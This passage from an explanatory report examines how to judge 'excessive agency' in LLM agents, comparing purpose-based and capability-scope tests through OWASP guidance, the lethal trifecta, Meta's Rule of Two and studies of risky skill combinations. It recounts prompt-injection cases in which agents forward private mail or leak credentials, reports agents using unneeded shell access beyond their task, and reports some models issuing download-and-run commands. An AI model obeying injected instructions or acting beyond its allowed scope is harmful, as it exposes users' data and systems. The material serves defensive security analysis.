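# Judging Excessive Agency by the Mismatch Between a Capability and Its Stated Purpose

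## What excessive agency means and what a test for it must do

Excessive agency is a security weakness in software built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when the model can do more than the application's job requires, so a bad output can lead to a damaging action. The name comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks.

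The weakness matters most in agents, which are systems where a language model chooses and carries out actions by calling tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a mailbox or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model picks a tool, receives the result, and uses it to pick the next step, often repeating this loop many times for a single request.

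Developers seldom write every tool themselves. Many tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a server, often run by another company, offer tools with written descriptions. The model uses these descriptions to choose which tools to call. An agent can also load an agent skill, which is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task such as preparing an expense report. OWASP calls all such add-ons "extensions".

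Permissions are separate from tools. A permission is what another system allows the agent to do once a call arrives. For example, an agent may have a tool for deleting files but an account that isn't allowed to delete anything on the file server. Or its account may have full rights over the server while its only tool reads files.

### OWASP's definition and its three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as whatever allows a model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" to lead to damaging actions, regardless of what caused those outputs. The cause may be a hallucination, a badly written request, or prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

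No current defence fully prevents prompt injection. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, a software-security firm, that a model receives its instructions and data through one channel, with nothing to reliably separate them. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but models have no equivalent. In Soroko's account, each defence therefore makes a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out. This is why OWASP focuses so heavily on what a deceived model can do.

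OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes, which can occur together.

- Excessive functionality means that the agent can reach functions it does not need. A developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository, but the extension the developer picks can also modify and delete them. Or a developer tries out an extension, drops it for a better one, and forgets to remove it.
- Excessive permissions means that other systems grant the agent's extensions more than they need. An extension for reading data connects to a database under an identity that can also insert, change and delete records. Another reads one user's files through an account that can open everybody's.
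- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent approval. An extension deletes a user's documents and never asks the user to confirm.

The first two causes depend on the "intended operation" of the system or application, a phrase that recurs in the entry. The ability to delete documents is excessive in an agent that only has to read them, but not in one whose job is to clear out old files. To apply this part of the definition, a reviewer therefore needs to know both what the agent can do and what somebody intends it to do.

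OWASP judges autonomy by possible damage rather than by purpose. It asks for human approval of high-impact actions, and deletion is high-impact even for an agent meant to clear files. OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended extensions where they can. An application that must write its output to a file could run a shell command, but "the scope for undesirable actions is very large", so a purpose-built file-writing extension is safer. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, goes further in this direction and treats an overly broad, poorly controlled scope of action as the core of the problem. The standard definition therefore already combines a test of purpose with a test of possible damage.

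### The mail summariser

OWASP illustrates all three causes with a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the extension the developer chose for accessing the mailbox can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing a prompt injection, which makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds to the attacker. In *LLM08*, the entry in OWASP's first list, the injection made the assistant send spam from the user's account instead.

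OWASP gives three remedies, and each removes a different cause:

1. The developer can switch to an extension that only reads mail. This removes the excessive functionality. The model may still obey the attacker, but it has no send function to call.
2. The developer can have the assistant sign in with read-only access through OAuth, a standard by which a user admits a program to an account with limited rights. This removes the excessive permissions. The send function is still there in the extension, and the mail service rejects the call.
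3. The developer can require the user to review every draft and press "send". This removes the excessive autonomy. The function and the permission both remain, and the attack now has to get past a person.

OWASP also mentions limiting how fast the extension can send messages, but only to reduce the damage. Such a limit would hinder spam much more than theft, since a single forwarded message can leak a password.

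None of these measures prevents the injection or removes the agent's ability to read private mail, which its job requires. The extension in the example is also a legitimate product. Its maker may well describe it as a complete mail client, and a send function fits that description. The function is excessive only in comparison with the assistant's narrower job. Whether a reviewer finds any excess can therefore depend on whether they judge the function against the extension's purpose or the assistant's.

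### From eighth place to third

OWASP's project on LLM risks began in 2023, and excessive agency has appeared in every edition of its top ten. It ranked eighth (LLM08) in the first list and sixth (LLM06) in the 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) published in November 2024. In the edition that OWASP (2026) released in August 2026, it ranks third (LLM03), behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information.

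The definition changed much less than the rank. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the 2026 entry with the same three causes and the same reference to intended operation. The Japanese IT company NTT Data Intellilink (2026) compared the editions and found no notable addition to the entry. It attributes the rise to the spread of agents, which made a known risk more visible. According to Eric's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026), a diagram in the new edition sorts the ten risks by their role in an attack, as entry points, amplifiers or final impacts. Excessive agency is mainly an amplifier, because it lets a successful injection cause a dangerous action rather than just a wrong sentence. It can also be an entry point, when the attack starts from a compromised tool.

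The ranking method also changed. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that automated classifiers then picked out the 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident data supplied a quarter of each entry's weight and the practitioners' vote supplied the rest. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not overturn it. The incident data can still change an entry's rank when it differs greatly from the vote.

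The vote and the incident record differed widely in places. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the record, and it rose from ninth to seventh.

The vote and the incidents agreed on excessive agency. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the application-security testing company Invicti, calls it the entry where the two agree most clearly. Michael Bargury, of the agent-security company Zenity, makes the same point in OWASP's September announcement (2026). How closely they agree is less certain, because Invicti's summary elsewhere lists sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. Both companies sell products in this field.

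This is decent evidence that the problem is real, but much weaker evidence about how to recognise excess in advance. The prompt injection example shows how far a public record can depart from the underlying risk. More importantly, an incident database includes only agents that did damage. Without data on agents that had the same surplus tools and never harmed anyone, a reviewer cannot work out how often a warning would have been a false alarm.

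### How to score a test

Four measures cover both kinds of error. Recall is the share of harmful items a test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

At a hypothetical company, staff have installed 100 mail extensions, 10 of which secretly copy messages to an outsider. A reviewer runs a test that flags 20 of the 100.

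| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is 12 out of 90, or about 13%. Precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either one is low. If the reviewer flags all 100 extensions, recall is 100% but precision is 10%, and F1 is 0.18. If the reviewer flags only one extension and is right, precision is 100% but recall is 10%, and F1 is again 0.18. An ordinary average would be 0.55 in both cases, which would make these useless tests look moderately good.

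Precision and F1 also depend on how common harm is. Suppose the company has 1,000 extensions, including the same 10 harmful ones, and the test's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. The test still catches 8 harmful extensions, but it now flags about 132 harmless ones. Precision falls from 40% to just under 6%, and F1 falls from 0.53 to about 0.11, although the test is no worse. Precision and F1 measured on a collection in which half the items are malicious are therefore a poor guide to performance in a marketplace where hardly any are.

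False alarms waste reviewers' time. They also make an agent less useful for no gain if a developer responds by removing a harmless capability. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, went further, telling ReversingLabs that restricting an agent's capabilities also makes it less able to find and repair its own security gaps.

The scores mean little until someone has settled what counts as harmful. A test that flags the send function in OWASP's mail extension is right if the aim is to find agents with more power than they need. If the aim is to find malicious software, the same flag is a false alarm, because the extension's maker meant no harm. A test that is good at finding excessive power may therefore be bad at finding malicious software, and vice versa.

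### Least privilege and three ways to judge excess

OWASP's remedies are based on the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. OWASP also borrows the paper's principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every request for access. For an agent, this means that the mail service or database, not the model, decides whether to allow an action.

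Least privilege leaves open what "the job" is and who describes it. For an ordinary program the answer rarely changes from one minute to the next, but an agent may summarise mail in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. There are three main ways to judge what is excessive:

- By stated purpose: a reviewer compares each capability with what its developer or seller gives as the reason for it, and counts as excess whatever that purpose does not need or does not explain.
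- By capability scope: a reviewer considers everything a tool, permission or model can do, whatever its purpose, and judges the damage that could result from it alone or in combination with others.
- By the task in hand: a reviewer, or an automatic control, looks at the request the agent is working on at that moment and counts as excess whatever the request does not call for.

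## The case for judging a capability by its stated purpose

Harmless software routinely does sensitive things. A backup program reads every file on a disk, and a deployment script uses the keys to a company's servers. A reviewer who flags every program that can read private files or use passwords will therefore flag many harmless ones. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a study of the scanners that screen public collections of agent skills, traced some of the scanners' false alarms to skills that had only used credentials, configuration files or an application's local data.

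Supporters of the purpose test think a reviewer should ask whether the software has a reason to perform the sensitive operation. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a method for finding malicious skills with small language models, instructs the model to work out what a skill is for and which capabilities are "necessary and proportionate to that purpose", then weigh any suspicious evidence against that list. Under these instructions, a sensitive capability alone does not imply malice, but strong unexplained or deceptive behaviour counts as evidence of it. *SkillSentry* (2026), which tests skills by running them in decoy environments, adds that suspicious code may never run, or the agent might have done the same thing without the skill.

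On this view, a capability that the stated purpose doesn't explain is either waste or a sign of something hidden, and a reviewer has good reason to act in either case.

Programs often hold permissions they don't need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which run as small separate functions on a cloud provider's machines. One application held permission for all 229 actions of Amazon's storage service but needed only one. Another held 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that it never called. The study's tool cut permissions by 83% to 99.8% in five applications. Advocates of the purpose test slightly overstate their case when they say such cuts have no downside, because somebody has to find out what a program needs and test the result. After the cuts, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before in a local simulation of Amazon's cloud, but only 21 did on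 the real cloud.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 confirmed malicious skills that each paired a harmless cover story with a covert payload. One posed as a coding agent and ran its payload during installation, before the user had given any commands. Because all 82 are malicious, they can't be used to estimate how many harmless skills also contain something their purpose doesn't explain.

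### Mismatch as a set difference

The test can be written with three sets. Let C be the set of everything a system can do. Let P be its purpose, and let N(P) be the set of capabilities that P needs. The excess E is whatever belongs to C but not to N(P):

E = C − N(P)

OWASP's mail summariser can read and send mail, but its purpose only requires reading, so the ability to send is excessive. If we instead judge the extension by its own purpose as a full mail client, it needs both abilities and neither is excessive.

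Most of an agent's capabilities can be excess. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), the official server for the code-hosting site GitHub offers over 90 tools. Some delete files or logs, and others only read pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. For an agent that summarises pull requests, nearly all of these tools belong to E. The excess can also grow while the purpose stays the same. Almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools automatically, so if the server's owner adds a tool for deleting whole repositories, the agent gains it without anyone deciding that it should.

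The result also depends on how finely the reviewer describes each capability. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a tool that can retrieve any record from the sales database Salesforce when its job concerns only one type. If the reviewer writes "read records" in both sets, comparing them won't reveal the excess. *SkillSentry* addresses this with a "capability contract" for each skill, which lists the resources, operations, targets and output that the advertised task requires. Requesting more permissions does not widen the contract.

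A capability's target matters because some attacks use a capability that the skill needs for its stated purpose. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a malicious skill that sent users' stock-market queries through a proxy (a relay server) that the attacker controlled. Looking up share prices requires network access, so there is no visible mismatch if the list of expected capabilities includes only "network access". The mismatch appears only when the list names the servers the skill should contact.

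### Three readings of "needs"

The hardest part of applying the formula is determining N(P). A reviewer can read "needs" in at least three ways, and each leads to a different verdict on the mail summariser.

| Capability | Strictly necessary | Useful | Usual for mail software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new mail | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Search old mail | Excess | Needed, to explain a long thread | Needed |
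| Send mail | Excess | Needed, to email the user a daily summary | Needed |
| Delete mail | Excess | Excess | Needed |

On the strict reading, a capability is necessary for the stated purpose only if the assistant can't do its job without it. *SkillSentry* includes a permission in a skill's contract only if it meets this condition. European data-protection law has a similar requirement. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains that an organisation must choose ways of processing personal data that are necessary for its stated purpose, not merely appropriate to it.

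The strict reading goes wrong when there are two ways to do a job. Suppose an assistant has two mail-reading tools, either of which would be enough. Neither is strictly necessary, because the assistant could use the other, so both count as excess. But if both were removed, the assistant couldn't read mail.

Reading "needs" as "finds useful" avoids the false alarms that the strict reading tends to cause, but it tends to miss excessive capabilities. Almost any capability is useful on some occasion, and a developer who wants to keep the send function can always think of one.

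The third reading compares a system with others of its kind. *Purposes in law and in life* gives this reading some support, finding across four studies that people judge what an object or a rule is for mainly by current practice, and less by its maker's original intention or by moral value. But usual practice may be bad. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that servers typically provide far more tools than users need, and a reviewer who takes the typical server as the standard will approve the surplus. The reviewer must also choose which kind of system to compare with. Sending email is usual for mail clients, but it may not be for programs that only summarise it.

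### Purpose as part of a plan

Privacy research offers a more exact account of what it means for an action to be "for" a purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) took as their main case US health-privacy law, which lets hospital staff use patients' records for purposes such as treatment but not for gossip. They concluded that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for serving that purpose as well as possible.

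They model the planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices whose results depend partly on chance. It has five parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the person or program can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function t, where t(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward r(s, a), which measures how well action a in state s serves the purpose;
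- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones.

A strategy σ picks one action for each state. Its value in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever state comes next:

V(σ, s) = r(s, σ(s)) + γ × Σ t(s, σ(s))(s′) × V(σ, s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. An optimal strategy has the highest possible value in every state. Tschantz and colleagues also require the strategy to exclude redundant actions, meaning ones that neither raise nor lower the total.

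In their example, a hospital physician takes an X-ray and can send it for special analysis to a private practice that the physician owns. An auditor wants to know whether the physician sent it for treatment or for profit. There is a 90% chance that the X-ray is clear and the physician can make a diagnosis at once, for a reward of 12. Otherwise the physician needs the practice's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. The example doesn't specify γ, so this report uses 0.9.

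- If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the X-ray away first only delays the diagnosis, which makes it worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending is not part of the best plan, so the auditor can conclude that it was not for treatment.
- If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and stopping is worth 0. Sending is part of the best plan, even if the analysis then fails.
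- If the physician has already made the diagnosis, sending the X-ray gains and loses nothing. The rule against redundant actions excludes it.

This account of actions extends to capabilities if we let N(P) be the set of capabilities that at least one best plan with no redundant steps uses. A capability can then be necessary even if the system seldom uses it. The physician needs to send an X-ray only one time in ten, so a reviewer who looked at a few days of records might have thought the permission to send X-rays was unnecessary.

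The planning account also requires more than usefulness. In another example, a physician can either read a patient's record in a regional database, in case that patient comes in, or spend the time studying, which helps with every patient. Both are useful, but if the patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being next, reading the record is part of the best plan only if it would improve that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would.

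#### How people use the word

Tschantz and colleagues also tested their definition on members of the public recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents read that a hospital shares patients' records with outside specialists only for the purpose of treatment. They then judged four scenarios in which a case worker shared a record. The case worker's goal was either to treat the patient or to cut costs, and the specialist's treatment either succeeded or failed. The researchers analysed 187 responses after excluding 20 people who got basic facts about the scenarios wrong.

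When the goal was treatment, 97% of people thought the case worker had obeyed the policy if the treatment succeeded, and 95% thought so if it failed. When the goal was to cut costs, the figures were 24% and 17%. Most people judged by the plan, not the result. This is evidence against the rival view, implicit in some earlier methods, that an action is for a purpose only if it furthers that purpose.

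A minority of respondents excused the cost-cutting case worker, and some of them explained that someone trying to treat the patient would also have shared the record. Respondents also had an easier task than a software reviewer does. The survey told them the case worker's goal, and its mention of plans may have led them to think in terms of plans. A reviewer has only the software and what its maker says about it.

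#### What the account leaves open

The planning account handles two equally good plans better than strict necessity does, but it provides no basis for choosing between them. Suppose a physician can reach a diagnosis equally well by ordering an MRI scan or by consulting a specialist. Neither is necessary, but Tschantz and colleagues accept whichever the physician picks as being for diagnosis. Under this account, both of the assistant's mail-reading tools fall within N(P), so the excess is empty. Least privilege would still require the developer to remove one, but the account doesn't determine which one.

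A second gap is more serious for security. If the private practice earns a fee for each analysis, sending an unclear X-ray is part of the best plan for treatment and of the best plan for profit. The auditor sees the same action either way, so the physician has "tenable deniability", in the paper's term. Such an audit can therefore sometimes prove that someone broke the rule, but it can practically never prove that someone kept it. Similarly, software whose every capability fits its stated purpose may still serve another one.

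*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) notes that having several purposes at once causes further problems, because a single plan may contain actions that serve different purposes. The auditor also needs a model of the situation, including a score for how well each action serves the purpose. People also plan imperfectly, so the method can hold them to an unrealistic standard.

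### Microsoft's experiment on capability-intent mismatch

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a Microsoft paper from May, applies the idea to AI agents. It lists "capability-intent mismatch" as one of six kinds of risk for agents that run in the cloud. The mismatch occurs when an agent has tools beyond its intended purpose, which Goel attributes to coarse tools and deployment choices rather than malice. Goel also notes the opposite problem, in which an agent lacks a tool it needs, or N(P) − C in set terms.

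Goel built a small agent on GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, with five tools: reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running an automated pipeline. Goel tested the agent in four scenarios, one for each of four risks, and ran each ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs in all. A run counted as unsafe if the agent did anything beyond the scope of its task.

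In the mismatch scenario, the task required only reading and writing files. Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 40% of runs, typically by using the shell unnecessarily. When Goel limited the agent to a list of approved tools, the rate of unsafe runs fell to 0%. The task completion rate also fell, from 70% to 60%.

This is weak evidence that checking for mismatch identifies dangerous capabilities. The experiment counted use of the unneeded shell as unsafe, so removing the shell was almost certain to lower the rate. No secrets leaked in any of the mismatch runs, with or without the defence. In the other three scenarios, secrets leaked in 90% to 100% of the undefended runs. In one of those three, the agent could reach passwords and keys because they were stored in its environment, and removing them stopped the leaks completely. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, not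 an estimate of how common these risks are. It does show that a model will often use a more powerful tool than the job requires when one is available.

Goel also describes a coding agent that needs a shell to run tests and search code. An attacker hides instructions in a project's documentation, and the agent runs the suggested commands, which send its credentials to the attacker. The shell as a whole is not excessive, since it belongs to N(P), but Goel counts its ability to make outside network calls as a mismatch. That makes sense only if the reviewer judges each of the shell's abilities separately.

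### Three mismatches that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "mismatch" for at least three different comparisons. The mail assistant can illustrate all of them.

- Capability against purpose: the assistant's job is to summarise mail, but it can also send mail. This is the mismatch that E = C − N(P) describes, and a reviewer can find it before the assistant has done anything.
- Description against code: the extension's maker describes it as read-only, but its code copies messages to an outside server. A reviewer finds this by comparing what the maker wrote with what the program does.
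- Action against task: the assistant has a good reason to be able to send mail, because users sometimes ask it to reply. Today a user asks only for a summary, and it sends a message anyway. *SkillScope* (2026) looks for this kind of mismatch in agent skills, and a control has to know the current request to catch it.

Any of these can occur without the others. A mail client can match its description and still do more than a summariser needs. A description can also be wrong through carelessness, and *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* warns that an inaccurate declaration does not by itself establish malice. Goel's experiment combines two of the comparisons. The surplus shell was a mismatch between capability and purpose, but the 40% figure counts runs in which the agent acted outside its task.

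### The objection that purposes are vague

A developer can defeat the purpose test by writing a broad enough purpose. If an agent's stated purpose is to "help users be more productive", N(P) includes nearly every capability, so almost nothing counts as excess.

Supporters of the test reply that the company or marketplace that admits the software can reject such a statement and, until the developer supplies a better one, count any capability it fails to explain as excess. This makes the developer responsible for the explanation, and the developer knows best why each capability is there. European data-protection law similarly requires organisations to make their purposes explicit, and treats a person's consent as valid only for a specific purpose.

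The reply is good where somebody has the power to refuse, but honest developers also write poor statements or none at all. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examined false alarms in which a scanner had reported a gap between a skill's declared scope and its behaviour. In 18% of them, the skill did not explicitly declare its permissions.

Some tools are also broad by nature. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) points out that phone apps have well-defined uses, while MCP applications are general-purpose links between agents and a computer's resources. That makes it hard to decide in advance what they should be able to do. A shell tool, for example, has no narrow purpose to state. The reviewer can often use the agent's purpose instead, since an agent that uses a shell to run a project's tests has a narrow job. But a general assistant's purpose is broad too,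 so only the individual requests it receives have specific purposes. And refusing vague statements of purpose doesn't stop a developer from writing a precise but false one.

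## The case for judging a capability by what it can do

A precise but false statement of purpose can fool a reviewer who relies on it, but it doesn't affect the scope test, because the reviewer never considers it.

Even when a developer states a capability's purpose honestly, an attacker can use the capability for something else. A developer may give a mail assistant a send function so that it can email its user a daily summary. If someone takes control of the assistant through prompt injection, the same function will send whatever that person wants. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes an email that asks a user's assistant to forward password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox, both ordinary functions of mail software.

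The scope test is also easier to automate. The purpose test depends on a judgement about what the purpose needs. The scope test instead uses a list F of dangerous combinations. If C is again the set of everything the agent can do, the agent fails when, for any combination f in F:

f ⊆ C

This formula does not include the purpose P. A program can make the comparison in a fraction of a second and will always give the same answer. But somebody still has to decide which combinations belong in F and work out what belongs in C.

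### The lethal trifecta

Willison's list has only one combination, the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

Untrusted content lets the attacker give the agent instructions, private data gives the attacker something to steal, and external communication lets the agent send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

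External communication covers more than sending messages. An agent that can load an image from the web can put stolen text in the image's address, and the attacker's server will record it. Willison points out that a link can also leak the text if the user clicks it.

A single product can supply all three properties. GitHub's official MCP server could read private repositories as well as public issues, which an attacker could have written. It could also create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Each of these functions suits a tool for working with GitHub. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a similar case in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, where reading code and opening web pages also suit the tool's purpose. The security company PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page could make Antigravity's agent collect credentials and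 code, then use its browser to send them to a malicious site.

Willison names 17 products in which researchers found this kind of weakness between 2023 and mid-2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave. The fixes support the idea that removing one property stops the theft, but they do not show how many agents with all three properties would never have come to harm.

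The alternative is to keep all three properties and filter out the attacks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a test of 12 published defences by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers let attackers keep adjusting their attempts, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences.

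### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can use. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment.

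The rule allows a job that needs all three properties in one session, but the agent must not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Willison is stricter, telling people who combine tools from different sources to avoid the trifecta entirely.

The two rules also cover different kinds of damage. The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that can read and delete private files but cannot send data out does not meet the trifecta's conditions, even if an attacker can make it wipe a disk. The Rule of Two covers this agent because deletion changes state. Willison welcomed the addition of state changes for this reason.

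In *New prompt injection papers*, a forum discussion of the two papers, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) later objected that Meta's rule has a gap, because untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can cause harm together even without private data. For example, an attacker could leave a comment that makes an agent deface the public website it edits. Meta warns that meeting the rule does not protect against excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

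### Two mail assistants

OWASP's mail summariser has all three properties. Reading mail provides two of them, because the inbox holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. The surplus send function provides the third. Without that function, the summariser passes both rules, as long as it can't load images from web addresses in the messages it reads.

Meta's own example, Email-Bot, has a broader job. It summarises new mail, keeps track of older mail and sends replies for its user. The purpose test finds no excess here, since the job requires both reading and sending. Yet a spam message could still tell Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to an attacker. Meta suggests three ways to prevent this:

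- Email-Bot processes only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. This removes [A], but the assistant can no longer help with mail from strangers, and an attacker who takes over a friend's account can still reach it.
- Email-Bot has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. This removes [B] and, with it, most of the assistant's value.
- Email-Bot sends new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This restricts [C] and preserves most of the job.

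The draft check is also OWASP's third remedy for the summariser. The table compares the verdicts on four versions of a mail assistant.

| Job | What it can do | Purpose test | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise mail | Read | No excess | Passes | Passes |
| Summarise mail | Read, delete | Deleting is excess | Passes | Needs supervision |
| Summarise mail | Read, send | Sending is excess | Fails | Needs supervision |
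| Summarise and answer mail | Read, send | No excess | Fails | Needs supervision |

An assistant that answers mail passes the purpose test because it needs to send messages, yet it is as exposed to theft as a summariser with a surplus send function. This is the best argument for looking at scope. But scope alone doesn't tell the developer which property to remove, while the summariser's purpose makes it obvious that the send function should go.

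### Skills that become risky together

Agents often load several skills at once, which can create a dangerous combination of capabilities that no single skill has. One skill might read a user's expense files while another connects to a messaging service. The agent can then send the files out, although neither skill's author planned for this.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how common such combinations are. They downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and labelled each one with any of eight capabilities:

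- reading files;
- writing files;
- sending data over the network;
- receiving data over the network;
- reading environment settings, where programs often keep passwords;
- starting other programs;
- using credentials;
- collecting information about the computer.

A program assigned the labels by searching each skill's code and written instructions for a fixed set of text patterns. A match in either was enough for a skill to get the label.

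The researchers then defined ten risky combinations. A skill that can read files and send data, for example, matches "data exfiltration". One that can send data, write files and start programs matches "dropper", because it can download malicious software and run it. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched at least one combination on their own. The researchers counted the other 651 as individually safe, meaning only that they matched none of the ten.

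Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. The researchers merged the labels of each pair and found that 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%, matched at least one risky combination. Data exfiltration appeared in 72% of the matching pairs.

#### How reliable the labels are

The comparison is mechanical, but it can only be as accurate as the labels. To check them, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, label 50 of the skills independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance.

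Kappa averaged only 0.17 across the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for sending data over the network, 0.03 for reading files and slightly below zero for collecting information about the computer. Low agreement doesn't show which set of labels is wrong, but the search patterns make some obvious errors. For example, they can label a skill as using credentials when its instructions say "no API keys needed", because they match "API keys" regardless of the "no" before it.

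Wang and colleagues point out that the network label, which matters most to the result, is also the most reliable. This is only partly reassuring, because the most common combination also depends on the file-reading label, and without it the share of matching pairs would fall from 22% to about 12%.

#### What a match shows

The researchers also audited 200 matches, 20 for each combination. Two language models judged each match, and a person then reviewed every judgement. A match counted as valid if both skills really had the matched capabilities and the risk was plausible. Weighted by how common each combination is, 18.2% of matches were valid (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Only 2 of the 20 data-exfiltration matches were valid, compared with 9 of 20 for privilege escalation, which combines reading environment settings with starting programs.

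The 18.2% figure is an estimate of precision. It rests on one auditor, who saw both models' answers first. The audit also can't measure recall, because it included no pairs that the scan had cleared.

If the 18.2% applies equally to whole pairs, about 4% of all pairs carry a plausible risk. A user who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs. The scan would flag about ten of those pairs, and about two would carry a plausible risk.

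A plausible risk does not always lead to actual harm. Wang and colleagues gave three older Claude models the instructions for pairs of skills that matched the dropper combination, then directly asked each model to download a script and run it. They recorded the commands that the models issued, not whether the script ran. Each model had nine trials. Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the script in all nine, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other.

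The researchers tested whether the skills made a difference by putting the same request to six models from other companies and varying the installed skills. The models agreed to the request in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with the dropper pair. The risky pair therefore didn't make the models more likely to agree to cause harm.

The scope view concerns what an agent could do if it were willing. An agent with no way to send a file can't send one, even if it is willing. The six models had no tools and could only reply in text, so the control measured only willingness, and its result doesn't refute the scope view.

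In 27 trials that bear more directly on the argument about attackers, the malicious request arrived as a prompt injection, and none of the Claude models issued a forbidden command. But those trials used a prepared set of prompts, and the test of 12 defences suggests that an attacker who can keep trying would do better.

Wang and colleagues propose a checker that runs whenever a user installs a skill and takes less than a millisecond. It blocks the installation if the new skill completes one of the most serious combinations of capabilities, and warns about less serious ones. It can detect every listed combination if the capabilities are labelled correctly, but so far they often aren't.

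### Capability thresholds for whole models

Developers of the most advanced models apply the same reasoning to the models themselves. They set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they apply particular safeguards, much as export rules single out missiles by range and payload. A threshold applies regardless of the purpose for which the developer sells the model.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anthropic defines them:

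- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
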